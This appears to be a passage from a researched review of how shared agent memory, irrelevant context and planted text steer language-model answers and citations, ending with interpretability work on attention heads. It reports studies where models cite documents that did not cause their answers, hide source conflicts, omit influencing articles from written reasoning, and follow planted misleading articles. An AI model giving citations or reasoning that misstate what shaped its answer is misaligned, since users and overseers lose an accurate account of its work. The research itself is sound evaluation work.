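In October 2026, Ning and colleagues reported lower rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at 30% to 39% for leakage and 76.5% to 82% for deference. However, they used five memory systems that search for relevant entries instead of adding the whole list, so the lower rates may not be due entirely to the model.

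One of the five tasks in *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a model uses a memory only in the situations it applies to. GPT-5.6-sol got 90% to 92% of these questions right with three of the memory systems tested, but only 53% and 49% with the other two. The much weaker Qwen3-8B scored just over 50% with the first three systems and about 13% with the same other two. Those two systems may lose the conditions attached to a memory when they store or retrieve it. Even a capable model can misapply memories if the memory system supplies them badly.

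### How one user's "last year" becomes another's

In April 2026, Yang and colleagues tested what happens when several people share an assistant's memory. *No Attacker Needed* defines cross-user contamination through a paired comparison. Let *S* be the shared store before one user's exchange and *S*⁺ the store after the software has saved it. For a later user *u* with request *x*, the function *R* selects the stored material that the agent sees, and *f* gives the agent's answer:

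*y*⁻ = *f*(*u*, *x*, *R*(*S*, *u*, *x*))

*y*⁺ = *f*(*u*, *x*, *R*(*S*⁺, *u*, *x*))

Contamination has occurred if the saved exchange was valid for the person it came from, but changed the answer from *y*⁻ to *y*⁺ and made the result worse for the later user. Requiring the exchange to have been valid rules out deliberate attacks and ordinary mistakes.

In their example about counting patients "last year", a stored reading of the phrase as the past 12 months makes the agent answer 2 when the correct count is 0. In a shared memory like the one they tested, the saved entry would hold the question, some background information and the database code the agent wrote for the past 12 months. When a later user asked about the calendar year, the software would find that entry by searching for similar questions and add it to the context, and the agent would reuse the code.

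Both readings are reasonable. On June 1, the past 12 months include this spring, but the last calendar year ended five months ago, so two patients admitted in April would count only under the 12-month reading.

### Three types of contamination in two shared systems

Yang and colleagues distinguish three types of contamination by what carries over: the meaning of a term (semantic), a rule for processing or presenting results (transformation), or a way of working (procedural).

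They tested two designs for sharing. The first, EHRAgent, writes code to query hospital records and keeps past questions and solutions in a shared memory. They ran it on two medical databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. The second was an assistant for a simulated Slack workspace, which could see its full conversation history with all users. The table shows how often the saved exchange changed the later user's result.

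| Type | Example of a convention that carried over | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | "Lab tests" include microbiology cultures | 59.3% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| Transformation | Report "zero" or "nonzero" instead of a number | 68.9% | 66.7% | 20.0% |
| Procedural | Ignore messages with links when counting a user's activity | 44.4% | 63.6% | 66.7% |
| All types | | 59.6% | 70.7% | 57.4% |

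In one Slack case, a user and the assistant agree that the #general channel is only for official announcements. Someone else later asks the assistant to post a survey in the channel with the most members, which is #general. The assistant posts it in #random instead, where it reaches half as many people. Formatting rules seldom made a Slack reply wrong, which probably explains Slack's low transformation rate.

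Most of the failures were hard to notice. In eICU, 98% of them were wrong answers and 2% produced no answer, compared with 41% producing no answer in MIMIC-III. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to MIMIC-III's more complex structure, which made borrowed code more likely to break. The simpler database was therefore riskier in one respect, because borrowed code usually ran and returned a believable number.

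These rates apply only once a conflicting convention has reached the context. The researchers wrote all 34 conventions by hand so that each would make a later answer wrong, and paired them with similar questions that the agent had answered correctly without them. The hospital agent's memory held only five entries after the exchange, and the software retrieved four of them for each question, so the convention was almost certain to be included. In a company's memory with thousands of entries, the convention would often be left out. The samples are also small. For example, the semantic rate for each database is based on three conventions. The only agent model was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so newer models may be better at detecting that a saved solution answers a slightly different question.

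### Other users' preferences, with labels

*Learning from Others, Acting for You*, published in September 2026, reports a test of whether agents do better when each stored entry is labelled with the user it belongs to. The test used Qwen 3.6-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4-26B and Gemini 3 Flash. The agents carried out service tasks, such as arranging deliveries and travel, and wrote code to a particular user's requirements.

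In one set-up, each search for preferences returned up to ten entries. At least seven were normally reserved for the current user, and the rest could come from other users. The software labeled each entry with its source and included an instruction to treat other users' preferences only as weak hints. For the coding tasks, the prompt explicitly barred other users' rules from overriding the current user's.

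The agents still sometimes applied the wrong person's preferences. The researchers checked failed tasks and confirmed misuse only if the agent had adopted a specific value from another user, the current user's preferences didn't support that value, and it directly violated the requirement the agent failed to meet. They found misuse in 3.5% of 6,809 failed service tasks and 3.4% of 4,904 failed coding tasks. The coding rate ranged from 0.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 10.7% for Gemma 4-26B.

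For the service tasks, the misuse rate is about 2.5% of all attempts, successful or not. Including successful attempts hardly changes the coding rate, because nearly every coding task failed at least one requirement. Both figures leave out misuse that didn't break a requirement. They also depend on Qwen 3.6-27B, which judged every case three times, and a case counted only if all three judgments confirmed it. Accepting a majority of the three would raise Gemma's rate to 17.1%.

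The researchers also compared overall scores, which doesn't require a judge to decide whose preference caused an error. They ran agents that could learn general methods from other users but see only the current user's preferences. These agents scored 1.3 to 7.6 points higher out of 100 on the coding tasks, depending on the model, and 0.2 to 3.2 points higher on the service tasks. Some of the difference may come from other users' entries displacing the current user's. When the researchers stopped reserving places and ranked all preferences by similarity, fewer than two of the ten entries belonged to the current user on average, and scores fell.

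These misuse rates are far below the 57% to 71% that Yang and colleagues found. The labels and instructions may have helped, and the models were newer. But the preferences also weren't chosen to conflict with the task, so many of them probably never had a chance to cause an error. So although the two studies show that the labels didn't prevent every mistake, they don't show how much the labels helped.

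### When the project's own records are the problem

An assistant can also get a project wrong without any outside material, because it fails to combine information from the project's own records correctly. Ding, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Taking the Pulse of Enterprise Workflows*, measured this in November 2026 with PULSE, a benchmark of 1,573 questions about 30 synthetic company projects. The records include chats, meeting transcripts, documents and code changes. The questions ask which promises are still open, what has changed, and which updates a particular employee hasn't seen.

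Most answers are lists, which the researchers score with F1. This combines the share of listed items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model listed, and 100 is a perfect score. They gave the same model, GPT-5.6-sol, different amounts of help:

| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The results of its own searches | 31.4 |
| The project's full history up to the date in the question | 52.9 |
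| Only the records needed for the answer | 66.9 |
| Those records and an explicit account of the project's state | 78.1 |

The gain from 31.4 to 52.9 comes mainly from including evidence that the searches had missed. The next step, which is the most relevant to interference, kept only the records necessary for the answer, about 2.5% of the full history, and raised the score by 14 points. Less interference could account for some of that gain, but the input was also much shorter, and the model no longer had to identify the relevant records.

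Given only the necessary records, the model still scored 33 points below a perfect score. Irrelevant records can't explain those errors because the context contained none. Adding an account of the project's state raised the score by 11 points, although the account described the same evidence.

In one example, an employee had promised to handle an integration and to lead an update to a data pipeline. By the date in the question, the integration was done and the update was still open. The search agent found an unrelated promise. When given exactly the right records, the model found both promises but marked both as completed. It answered correctly only when it also received the account of the project's state. Better search would have prevented the search agent's error but not the model's mistake about the status of the update.

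The model still did worst on questions about what a particular employee had seen, scoring 65.8 even with the most help. It sometimes worked out the correct state for the whole team and then gave it as that employee's view. This resembles the out-of-scope errors in *MisleadQA*, since the information was true of the team but not of the employee.

PULSE gives the model the history of one project at a time in the full-history test, so it doesn't measure how often models mix up two projects. An assistant that holds contracts for clients A and B could give the wrong notice period for A because it used B's contract or because it missed an amendment to A's. If removing B's files doesn't correct the answer, a missed amendment may be the cause, and keeping the clients' files apart won't fix that.

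## Why can a well-cited answer still have been steered?

A citation check compares a statement with a passage, so it can't detect anything else that influenced the statement. An assistant might interpret one client's contract using another client's definitions, or leave out a conflicting document, and every citation in its answer could still be correct. Researchers have shown that some models choose citations partly by matching words, which makes a citation weak evidence of where an answer came from. They have much less evidence on how often uncited material changes the answer.

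### Support and cause

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds what caused the model to produce it. The paper mainly concerns causes in the training data, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues apply the same terms to the context. A common test of support is whether a person would accept the statement if it began with "According to this source".

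Worledge and colleagues treat each kind of check as a function that returns a score. A support check, *v*(*z*, *d*), takes only the statement *z* and the document *d*. A causal check, *v_M*(*z*, *d*), also depends on the model *M*, because it requires finding out what the model would have written otherwise. A support check therefore gives the same score to a faithful citation and to a post-rationalized one that happens to be correct.

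The check can therefore miss an uncited passage that influenced the statement, or an interpretation that came from elsewhere, such as the working-day convention that moved client A's end date from July 1 to July 13. Because the check starts from the statements in the answer, it also misses relevant documents that the answer left out.

### Planting words in the wrong document

In December 2024, Wallat and colleagues tested whether Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, cites the documents it uses. They reasoned that if a citation reflects where an answer came from, adding irrelevant text elsewhere shouldn't move it as long as the answer stays the same. They used questions that people had typed into Google and gave the model five Wikipedia passages for each. The test has four steps:

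1. The model answers a question and cites its sources.
2. The researchers copy a short statement from the answer, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to a different document.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered document in its context.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites that document for the statement.

A phrase like "Emperor penguin" doesn't support any claim by itself. Wallat and colleagues treat a citation as evidence of post-rationalization if the model cites the document just because it contains the phrase.

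The model repeated the original statement in 63% to 70% of the new answers, and the researchers calculated citation rates from only those answers. The model cited the altered document in 12% of them when the researchers had picked the document at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

The paper's experiment measured how often one model from 2024 cited a document after researchers had planted a phrase in it, not what share of the model's ordinary citations name the wrong source. The paper's summary makes the broader claim that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats the figure as a finding about current RAG systems in general.

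### The Joker and the missing control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test in September 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024. One question was who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the article about him. They then added four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary, although the passage from the Ledger article was still in the context.

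Some citations might land on the altered passage even without the planted words, so Khan and Bhuyan added a control and subtracted it:

attributable rate = *P*(model cites the passage | words planted) − *P*(model cites the passage | no words planted)

In their main version, they planted the words in a passage that the search had returned but the answer hadn't cited. Without the planted words, the prompt is the original one, and the model didn't cite the passage when given that prompt, so the second term is zero. The attributable rate was 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI and 14.8% on HAGRID, three sets of questions with passages from Wikipedia. It was 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses web pages.

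Khan and Bhuyan summarize the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven, but the rate across all 1,123 statements from those three sets is 12.9%, which is closer to one in eight. Some moved citations would not mislead a reader badly. For 37% of the Natural Questions items, all five passages came from the same document, so the new citation might still lead to the right article.

The researchers inferred the zero in the control rather than running the original prompts a second time. Models can vary slightly between identical runs, so a few citations might have moved anyway, though probably not many. In another test, the researchers replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question and ran the control separately. Without planted words, the substituted passage was cited in 17 of 7,625 cases across all models. With planted words, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cited it in 2% to 11%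 of cases, depending on the question set.

The control matters most when the answer already cites the altered passage for a different sentence. Khan and Bhuyan first counted citations of that passage anywhere in the new answer, then counted only those attached to the sentence they had taken the planted words from.

| Question set | Cited anywhere, words planted | Cited anywhere, no words planted | Difference | Difference for the relevant sentence only |
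|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 points | +13.0 points |
| QAMPARI | 78.9% | 100% | −21.1 points | +13.0 points |
| HAGRID | 82.0% | 100% | −18.0 points | +19.7 points |
| RAGTruth | 89.6% | 100% | −10.4 points | +10.6 points |

The researchers chose passages that the original answer had cited, so the rate in the first column would have been 100% by definition without planting, and planting the words lowered it. Without this control, the first column would wrongly suggest a very high rate of post-rationalization. The last column shows that some citations did follow the planted words, though only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

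The control doesn't explain why Wallat and colleagues' 57% is so much higher than 14%. Both figures come from passages that the original answer hadn't cited, where the control should be at or near zero. The studies used different models, prompts and rules for choosing the planted words. Wallat and colleagues also counted only answers that repeated the original statement, while Khan and Bhuyan counted all answers because they found that the four words reappear in 60% to 74% of them even without planting.

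### Rewarding correct answers

Developers now train many search agents with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which the model is rewarded when software finds its final answer correct. Khan and Bhuyan tested three agents that other researchers had trained this way from the same Qwen model. The table shows how often each agent's citations followed the planted words in the main version of the test.

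| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent measurably improved on the original model. R-Search did worse on all four sets, but only the 3.0-point drop on RAGTruth was statistically significant. The training did little to encourage improvement, because an agent that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage still receives the full reward.

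The study could reliably detect only changes of at least about 7 points. On Natural Questions, a drop that size would halve the original rate, so training could have cut the rate by a quarter without the study detecting it. The study also gave every agent the same five passages, although these agents normally do their own searching. This may have made some of them more cautious. Search-R1 abstained on 52% of QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model. If it skipped the questions where citing was hardest, its rate would look better than it should.

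### The citation moves but the answer stays

In the Joker example, the planted words changed the citation but not the answer, which was right both times. This test therefore doesn't show that irrelevant text can change a model's answer.

It doesn't show that the first citation was wrong either. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the article about him and then decided where to put the citation by looking for matching words. This would fit *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026), which found that Llama-3.1-8B decides whether to cite largely by matching names in the question and the document, and that this process is partly separate from producing the answer.

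Khan and Bhuyan raise another possibility, that the model could cite the cartoon summary because its instructions seem to allow it. Their prompt tells the model to use only the passages, and after the planting, the summary does contain the words "Heath Ledger plays the". They haven't checked by hand how many of the moved citations this would explain. They also always put the words at the end of the passage, so part of the effect may come from that position.

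The planting test is therefore good evidence that a citation can fail to show where an answer came from. To find out whether uncited material affected the answer, researchers have to change that material and see whether the answer changes.

### Removing documents that the answer didn't cite

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes a case from June 2026 in which a model's citations were perfect but its output seemed to depend on much more than the documents it cited. Faizan and Alharthi gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct ten documents and asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly identified both men as American and cited exactly the two documents that the test's makers had marked as evidence.

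The researchers then removed each document in turn, as in a leave-one-out test, and scored the change in the output:

influence = 0.8 × (change in the words of the answer) + 0.2 × (change in the citations)

Each change ranges from 0, when the two versions share all their words or citations, to 1, when they share none. By this score, seven of the eight uncited documents were influential, while one of the two cited documents was not. Faizan and Alharthi suggest that the other documents, some about other American filmmakers, reinforced the pattern of answering "American".

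This is a single example, and the score is crude because it counts changed words. A rewording of the same answer can score as high as a change from yes to no. The cut-off for "influential" is normally the median score of the ten documents, so about half of them pass however small their effects are. The average score was 0.97 out of 1, so even the lowest-scoring document must have scored at least 0.65, and removing any document changed most of the output. The model may have written its reply differently whenever the prompt changed. Faizan and Alharthi evaluated answers and citations on 7,405 questions, but they turned off the removal test for that evaluation because it would have needed about eleven runs per question.

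Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) provide somewhat broader evidence in *Why Neighborhoods Matter*. They tested agents that explore a knowledge graph, a network of entries about people, places and things connected by their relationships. The agents used Mistral-Small-4-119B and typically visited 10 to 12 entries but cited only about two. The researchers removed different groups of entries and reran the agents on 25 questions that the model couldn't answer from training. The table gives the range across three versions of the agent.

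| Entries removed | Answers that changed | Correct answers out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 18 to 20 |
| Those the agent had cited | 68% to 76% | 8 to 10 |
| A random set of the same size, not cited | 31% to 36% | 19 to 21 |
| Those the agent had visited but not cited | 32% to 44% | 15 to 17 |

The citations clearly identified important evidence, because removing the cited entries did by far the most damage. Removing the uncited entries reduced each agent's correct answers by only two or three, which could be chance, and changed its answers only slightly more often than random removal did. But random removal isn't a fair comparison here, because it took out only about as many entries as the agent had cited, while each agent had visited roughly nine or ten entries without citing them.

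Accuracy fell without the uncited entries, so if the effect is real, they mostly helped. An agent may need to read one entry to find the next, even if its answer doesn't cite the first. Uncited influence is a problem only when the material doesn't apply to the question, and neither study measured how often that happens.

### Influential articles that left the reasoning unchanged

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning might reveal influences that the citations omit. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to predict news events. They gave the model several news articles with each question, then removed one article at a time and compared its average forecast over three runs with its average when it had all the articles.

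They made 1,303 such comparisons. In 460 of them, removing the article moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it usually does between runs with all the articles present. Overall, the size of the forecast change was only weakly related to the size of the reasoning change (a rank correlation of 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect match).

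The 23% may be too high, because the model's forecasts vary from run to run and an average of three runs could move by 5 points by chance. Removing an article that had no influence shouldn't change the reasoning. The researchers measured such changes by comparing words and strings of characters, which could also miss a short but important difference, such as "likely" becoming "unlikely" in a long text.

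In a second experiment, the model cited the evidence that influenced it much more often. The researchers had another model write a misleading article for each of 489 questions and added it to the prompt. The forecasting model followed the fake article and cited it in 81.2% of cases, and followed it without mentioning it in 2.5% (12 questions). Perhaps a fake article aimed directly at the question gives the model something obvious to discuss, while a real article that agrees with several others can shift the forecast without adding a new argument. Sarfati and colleagues caution that the rates from the two experiments aren't directly comparable because they have different denominators.

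### The same question with and without the evidence

Another way to test whether a model relies on its context is to remove the crucial information and see whether the model stops answering. Zhang, Peng and colleagues built a benchmark on this idea in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (October 2026). In each of its 3,344 pairs of contexts, one context contains enough information to answer the question. The other is nearly identical, but the researchers have replaced, removed or blurred a key fact. They instruct the model to answer only from the context, so it should answer when given the first and abstain when given the second.

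For a question *q* with a sufficient context *c*⁺ and an insufficient context *c*⁻, the strictest score is

strict accuracy = *P*(correct answer with *c*⁺ and abstention with *c*⁻)

A model that always answers can do well on the first half of this test but must fail the second, and the reverse is true of a model that always abstains. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the benchmark's four parts.

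| Model | Correct with enough information | Answered without enough information | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning | 81.4% | 56.6% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, without reasoning | 78.5% | 27.9% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 78.4% | 17.3% | 64.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 76.5% | 23.0% | 57.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 37.9% | 12.2% | 32.4% |

In the paired test, reasoning slightly improved Qwen3.6-27B's performance when the context was sufficient, but it also doubled the rate at which the model answered without enough information. A test with only sufficient context would have missed this increase. Reasoning raised the rate in 10 of the 12 models that Zhang and colleagues tested with and without reasoning, although it lowered it for Qwen3.5-9B.

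The researchers tested 39 models, counting the two modes separately. They say 35 were more likely to answer when they should have abstained than to abstain when they should have answered, but their averages show this for 34. Every model sometimes gave the correct answer after it had been removed from the context, and within most model families, larger models did so more often. With the original context, such an answer would have looked fully supported, even though the model could evidently have produced it from training.

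The test removes the evidence and expects the model to abstain. This assumes that the model should ignore its own knowledge, which suits an assistant working with private contracts better than a general one. A user who asks for the capital of Germany would rather get "Berlin" than an abstention. If the model still answers, the test also doesn't identify what it relied on instead, which could be its training or another document in the context.

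### Is support all a reader needs?

One could object that a reader only needs the cited source to support the answer. Someone who asks about client A's notice period can open A's contract, read "30 days" and rely on it. The notice period is the same whether the model read the clause first or guessed correctly and found the clause afterwards. Human writers also recall facts and look up references later.

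Support is also easier to measure. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes that faithfulness has no gold-standard measure when the model's actual reasoning is unknown, so researchers have to use indirect tests. Ordinary failures of support may be the more urgent problem in some fields. For *Faithful by Design* (2026), an annotator rated AI summaries of clinical trials from 1 (clearly unfaithful) to 3 (fully faithful). Unsupported claims were the worst problem, averaging 1.55, while selective reporting averaged 2.71.

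The objection is right about checking a single fact, as long as the statement makes clear which case it concerns and the source is reliable. It is less convincing when an answer's value depends on how the model interpreted, selected or left out material.

How a model interprets its sources can change an answer's meaning without making any sentence false. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared the sentiment of sources and their summaries and found that models changed the framing in 21.86% of instances. Some of those changes may be harmless effects of shortening. But if a summary keeps a treatment's benefits and shortens the section on its risks, every sentence can match the source and still leave the reader with too favorable an impression. *JANUS* (2026) draws on earlier research into this effect in human communication, where people sometimes use true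 statements to mislead deliberately.

The documents a model reads can steer its answer before it starts writing. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) examines agents that search repeatedly and write long reports with citations. Such a report can mislead if the agent happened to read documents that lean one way. Checking the citations wouldn't reveal this, because they don't include the documents the agent missed. The researchers developed a method that estimates which way the available documents lean overall, adjusting for how likely the agent was to select each one. When they ranked the documents in opposing ways, this estimate changed 39.4% less than a simple average of the documents the agent had read.

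An answer can hide a disagreement between sources by leaving out one side, even when the model was given both. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave Qwen 0.8B, a very small model, pairs of contradictory documents and told it to describe any conflict before answering. It acknowledged the conflict in only 35.3% of its answers. In one case, the first document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the second to 1989, and the model answered 1989 without mentioning the other date. A citation to the second document would pass a check of whether the source supports the answer, although the correct year is 1996.

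Larger models have a similar problem. In tests by Liu and colleagues, even detailed rules telling GPT-5.4-Mini to point out conflicts made little difference. Automatic judges may also miss the omissions. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that models acting as judges too rarely use the verdict meant for claims that are literally true but leave out important context.

A reader can find many of these errors, without knowing what caused them, by comparing the answer with every source instead of only the cited one. That comparison would reveal the second Pokémon date.

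Evidence about what caused a model's answer matters more when no source contains that answer. No news article states that an event has a 62% chance of happening, so a reader can't look up whether a forecast is right. Until the outcome is known, the reader has to judge the forecast by the evidence behind it. The forecasting study suggests that the model's written reasoning doesn't always show which articles influenced the forecast.

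Developers also need to know what caused an error to fix it. Worledge and colleagues note that checking an answer against outside sources does little to explain why the model produced it. In their example, a law firm needs outside sources to confirm that a draft follows local law, but also needs to know which earlier documents the draft borrowed from. If a clause came from client B's agreement, the firm might want to remove it from client A's draft even if it is lawful and correctly cited, because B may have negotiated it for reasons that don't apply to A.

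## What happens inside the model?

Irrelevant text seems to interfere with small open models in two ways. It makes its own words more likely to appear in the output, and it weakens the support that the question's words give to the right answer. Researchers have traced both effects to particular parts of these models, but they have hardly tested whether large models work the same way.

### From the prompt to the next word

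Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to every list, so each token's representation changes from layer to layer. Researchers call this running representation the residual stream.

Two kinds of components, attention heads and MLPs, make the additions. Attention heads move information between positions. At each token, a head assigns weights that add up to 1 to that token and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of information from them. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads. MLPs work on one position at a time and add associated information, such as facts about a country at the country's name.

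Some attention heads specialize. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes heads in the early language model BERT that linked verbs to their direct objects. It also describes induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, these heads make B a more likely prediction.

After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final position to give every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It then converts the logits ℓ into probabilities:

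*P*(*t*) = exp(ℓ*ₜ*) / Σ*ᵤ* exp(ℓ*ᵤ*)

If the logit of "Berlin" falls by 2.3 while another token's stays the same, the odds of "Berlin" against that token fall to a tenth of what they were. "Berlin" can also become less likely when its own logit stays the same, if another token's logit rises.

### Words in the prompt become likelier in the answer

Contextual entrainment raises the rivals. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, measured it as the change in a word's logit when a text containing that word comes before the question:

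Δ*ₜ* = ℓ*ₜ*(with context) − ℓ*ₜ*(without context)

The experiments tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The context could be a fact about something else or a single random word, such as "Promotion" before a question about the color of mangoes. Appearing in the context could make a word 10 to 100 times more likely, typically from a starting probability between 0.001% and 0.1%. Induction can't explain this, since a prompt with a random word contains no repeated pattern to continue. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, even when they concerned a different case from the question.

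To find the heads responsible for entrainment in Llama-3.1-8B, Niu and colleagues attached an adjustable switch to each head and searched for a small set whose removal most favored the right answer over the distractor. For questions about capital cities, they found 36 such heads. Without context, the distracting city ranked about 1,757th on average among possible next tokens. Adding the context raised it to about 38th, and switching off the 36 heads lowered it again to about 1,290th. The right answer had an average rank of 1.00 throughout, so on these questions entrainment almost never made the distractor the top prediction.

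The interference can extend to whole answers. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) put one statement before each factual question. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has only learned to continue text, answered 79.4% of questions correctly without a statement, 44.7% after a true statement about another case, and 22.4% after a false statement about the right case. The version trained to follow instructions fell from 79.2% to 73.0% and 55.3%, respectively. Some of the base models' losses may have another cause, since the base version of Gemma-2-9B did much worse after the true statements (7.6%) than after the false ones (29.3%).

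The evidence on model size is mixed. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, tested seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. As the models grew, the boost a false answer got from appearing in the context fell from 9.69 to 2.30 logits, while the boost for a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. They fitted both trends with a power law in the number of parameters, with exponents of −0.33 for false answers and +0.22 for random words, so a tenfold increase in size roughly halves the first boost and raises the second by about two thirds. But Liu and Chu, who scored whole sentences in newer models of up to 72 billion parameters, found that entrainment by false statements increased slightly with size. Neither trend is a safe basis for predictions about today's largest models.

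### One set of heads or many?

Niu and colleagues found a different set of heads for each kind of fact, from 30 heads for countries' languages to 110 for companies' products. They concluded that the heads are specific to the task. If so, switching off entrainment would require disabling a separate set for capitals, colors, tools and so on.

In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) tested how distractors affect Llama-3.1-8B on 19 kinds of fact. Each distractor was a true statement about another case, such as the first sentence in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". A prompt that contains client B's contract and asks about client A's notice period has the same form.

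The margin is the logit of the right answer minus that of the distractor. If the distractor reduces the margin by *D*, and switching off a set of heads raises it by Δ, the recovery is *R* = Δ / *D*. A value of 1 means that switching off the heads restored exactly the margin lost. The analysis covers only the cases where the distractor cut the margin by at least 0.5, about three quarters of the total.

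| The 80 heads switched off | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Found by searching all kinds of fact together | 1.46 |
| Found by searching the same kind of fact | 1.40 |
| Found by searching related kinds of fact | 1.31 |
| Found by searching related kinds, leaving out the shared heads | 0.96 |
| Chosen at random | −0.09 |

Of the 80 heads from the combined search, 75 also appeared in at least one search on a single kind of fact, but heads found on one kind still worked best on that kind. Zheng and Shi conclude that entrainment has a shared core with more specialized parts around it, and they found a similar pattern in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Consistent with this, Liu and Chu found that a shared set of 2% to 4% of the heads roughly halved entrainment across six models, and that sets fitted to each kind of fact nearly eliminated it.

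Turning off the shared heads also did less damage than turning off the heads for capitals. Without any distractor, the unmodified model had the right answer among its top three tokens 82.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% with the shared heads off and 72.3% with the heads for capitals off. Turning off the shared heads did make the model somewhat worse at learning made-up word pairings from examples in the prompt, where the right answer was among the top ten 61.0% of the time instead of 66.9%.

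Recovery above 100% suggests that switching heads off does more than undo the distractor's effect. When Zheng and Shi instead replaced the shared heads' outputs with those from a run without the distractor, recovery was 60%. That is probably the better estimate of how much of the distractor's effect passes through these heads at the answer position.

### How a sentence about computers weakens "Berlin"

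Entrainment doesn't explain why the right answer's own logit should fall when the context contains no competing answer. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja and colleagues, November 2026) investigated this. The table shows how different texts changed the logit of "Berlin" when placed before "The capital of Germany is". The last column converts each change into odds against a rival whose logit stays the same.

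| Text before the question | Kind of context | Change in logit | Odds of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | Gold | +4.8 | 120 times higher |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Related, about another case | +1.8 | 6 times higher |
| "Calculator." | Random | −0.2 | 1.2 times lower |
| "Computers are useful." | Irrelevant | −1.1 | 3 times lower |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | Irrelevant | −2.3 | 10 times lower |
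| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | False | −2.6 | 13 times lower |

In this example, the longer sentence about computers lowered the logit of "Berlin" almost as much as a false statement about Germany did. Across the whole set of factual questions, a short irrelevant sentence lowered the right answer's logit by 0.38 to 1.45 on average in four of the five models tested, and raised it by 0.52 in the fifth, Qwen2.5-7B.

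Kukreja and colleagues followed the computation through several stages:

1. MLPs add associated information at "Germany", and they do the same at "Computers". The irrelevant sentence leaves the information at "Germany" practically unchanged, so the model hasn't lost what it knows about the country.
2. Some heads copy the unrelated words to the final position, at "is", where the model predicts the next token. The researchers confirmed this by swapping the content at one position while holding the heads' attention fixed. The heads' output shifted towards the new word.
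3. Heads in the middle layers pick out text that could answer the question. They gave a gold answer 19% to 27% of their attention and unrelated filler about 1%.
4. "Berlin" loses support all the same. Skipping the sentence about computers at one stage doesn't remove what other heads have already carried to the final position.

To find where the interference occurs, the researchers ran each question without context and saved the outputs of the attention heads in the middle third of the model at the final position. Inserting these outputs into a run with irrelevant context recovered 41% to 90% of the lost logit, but inserting them into a run with a gold passage removed 45% to 87% of the passage's benefit. These ranges exclude Qwen2.5-7B, where the replacement recovered nothing after a long irrelevant paragraph and removed 33% of the gold passage's benefit. The same middle layers therefore handle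 both useful and useless context, so replacing all of their attention outputs isn't a practical defense.

### Finding the intrusion heads

The researchers next looked for individual heads that attend to irrelevant text and also support the right answer less when it is present. They called these intrusion heads and scored each one by averaging the following quantity over many prompts:

*a* × max(0, *c*₀ − *c*₁)

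Here *a* is the share of attention that the head gives to the irrelevant text from the final position. The head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit is *c*₀ without the text and *c*₁ with it. If a head gives "Computers are useful" 30% of its attention and its contribution to "Berlin" falls from 0.5 to 0.3, it scores 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.06. A head that copies "Computers" but contributes as much to "Berlin" as before scores zero.

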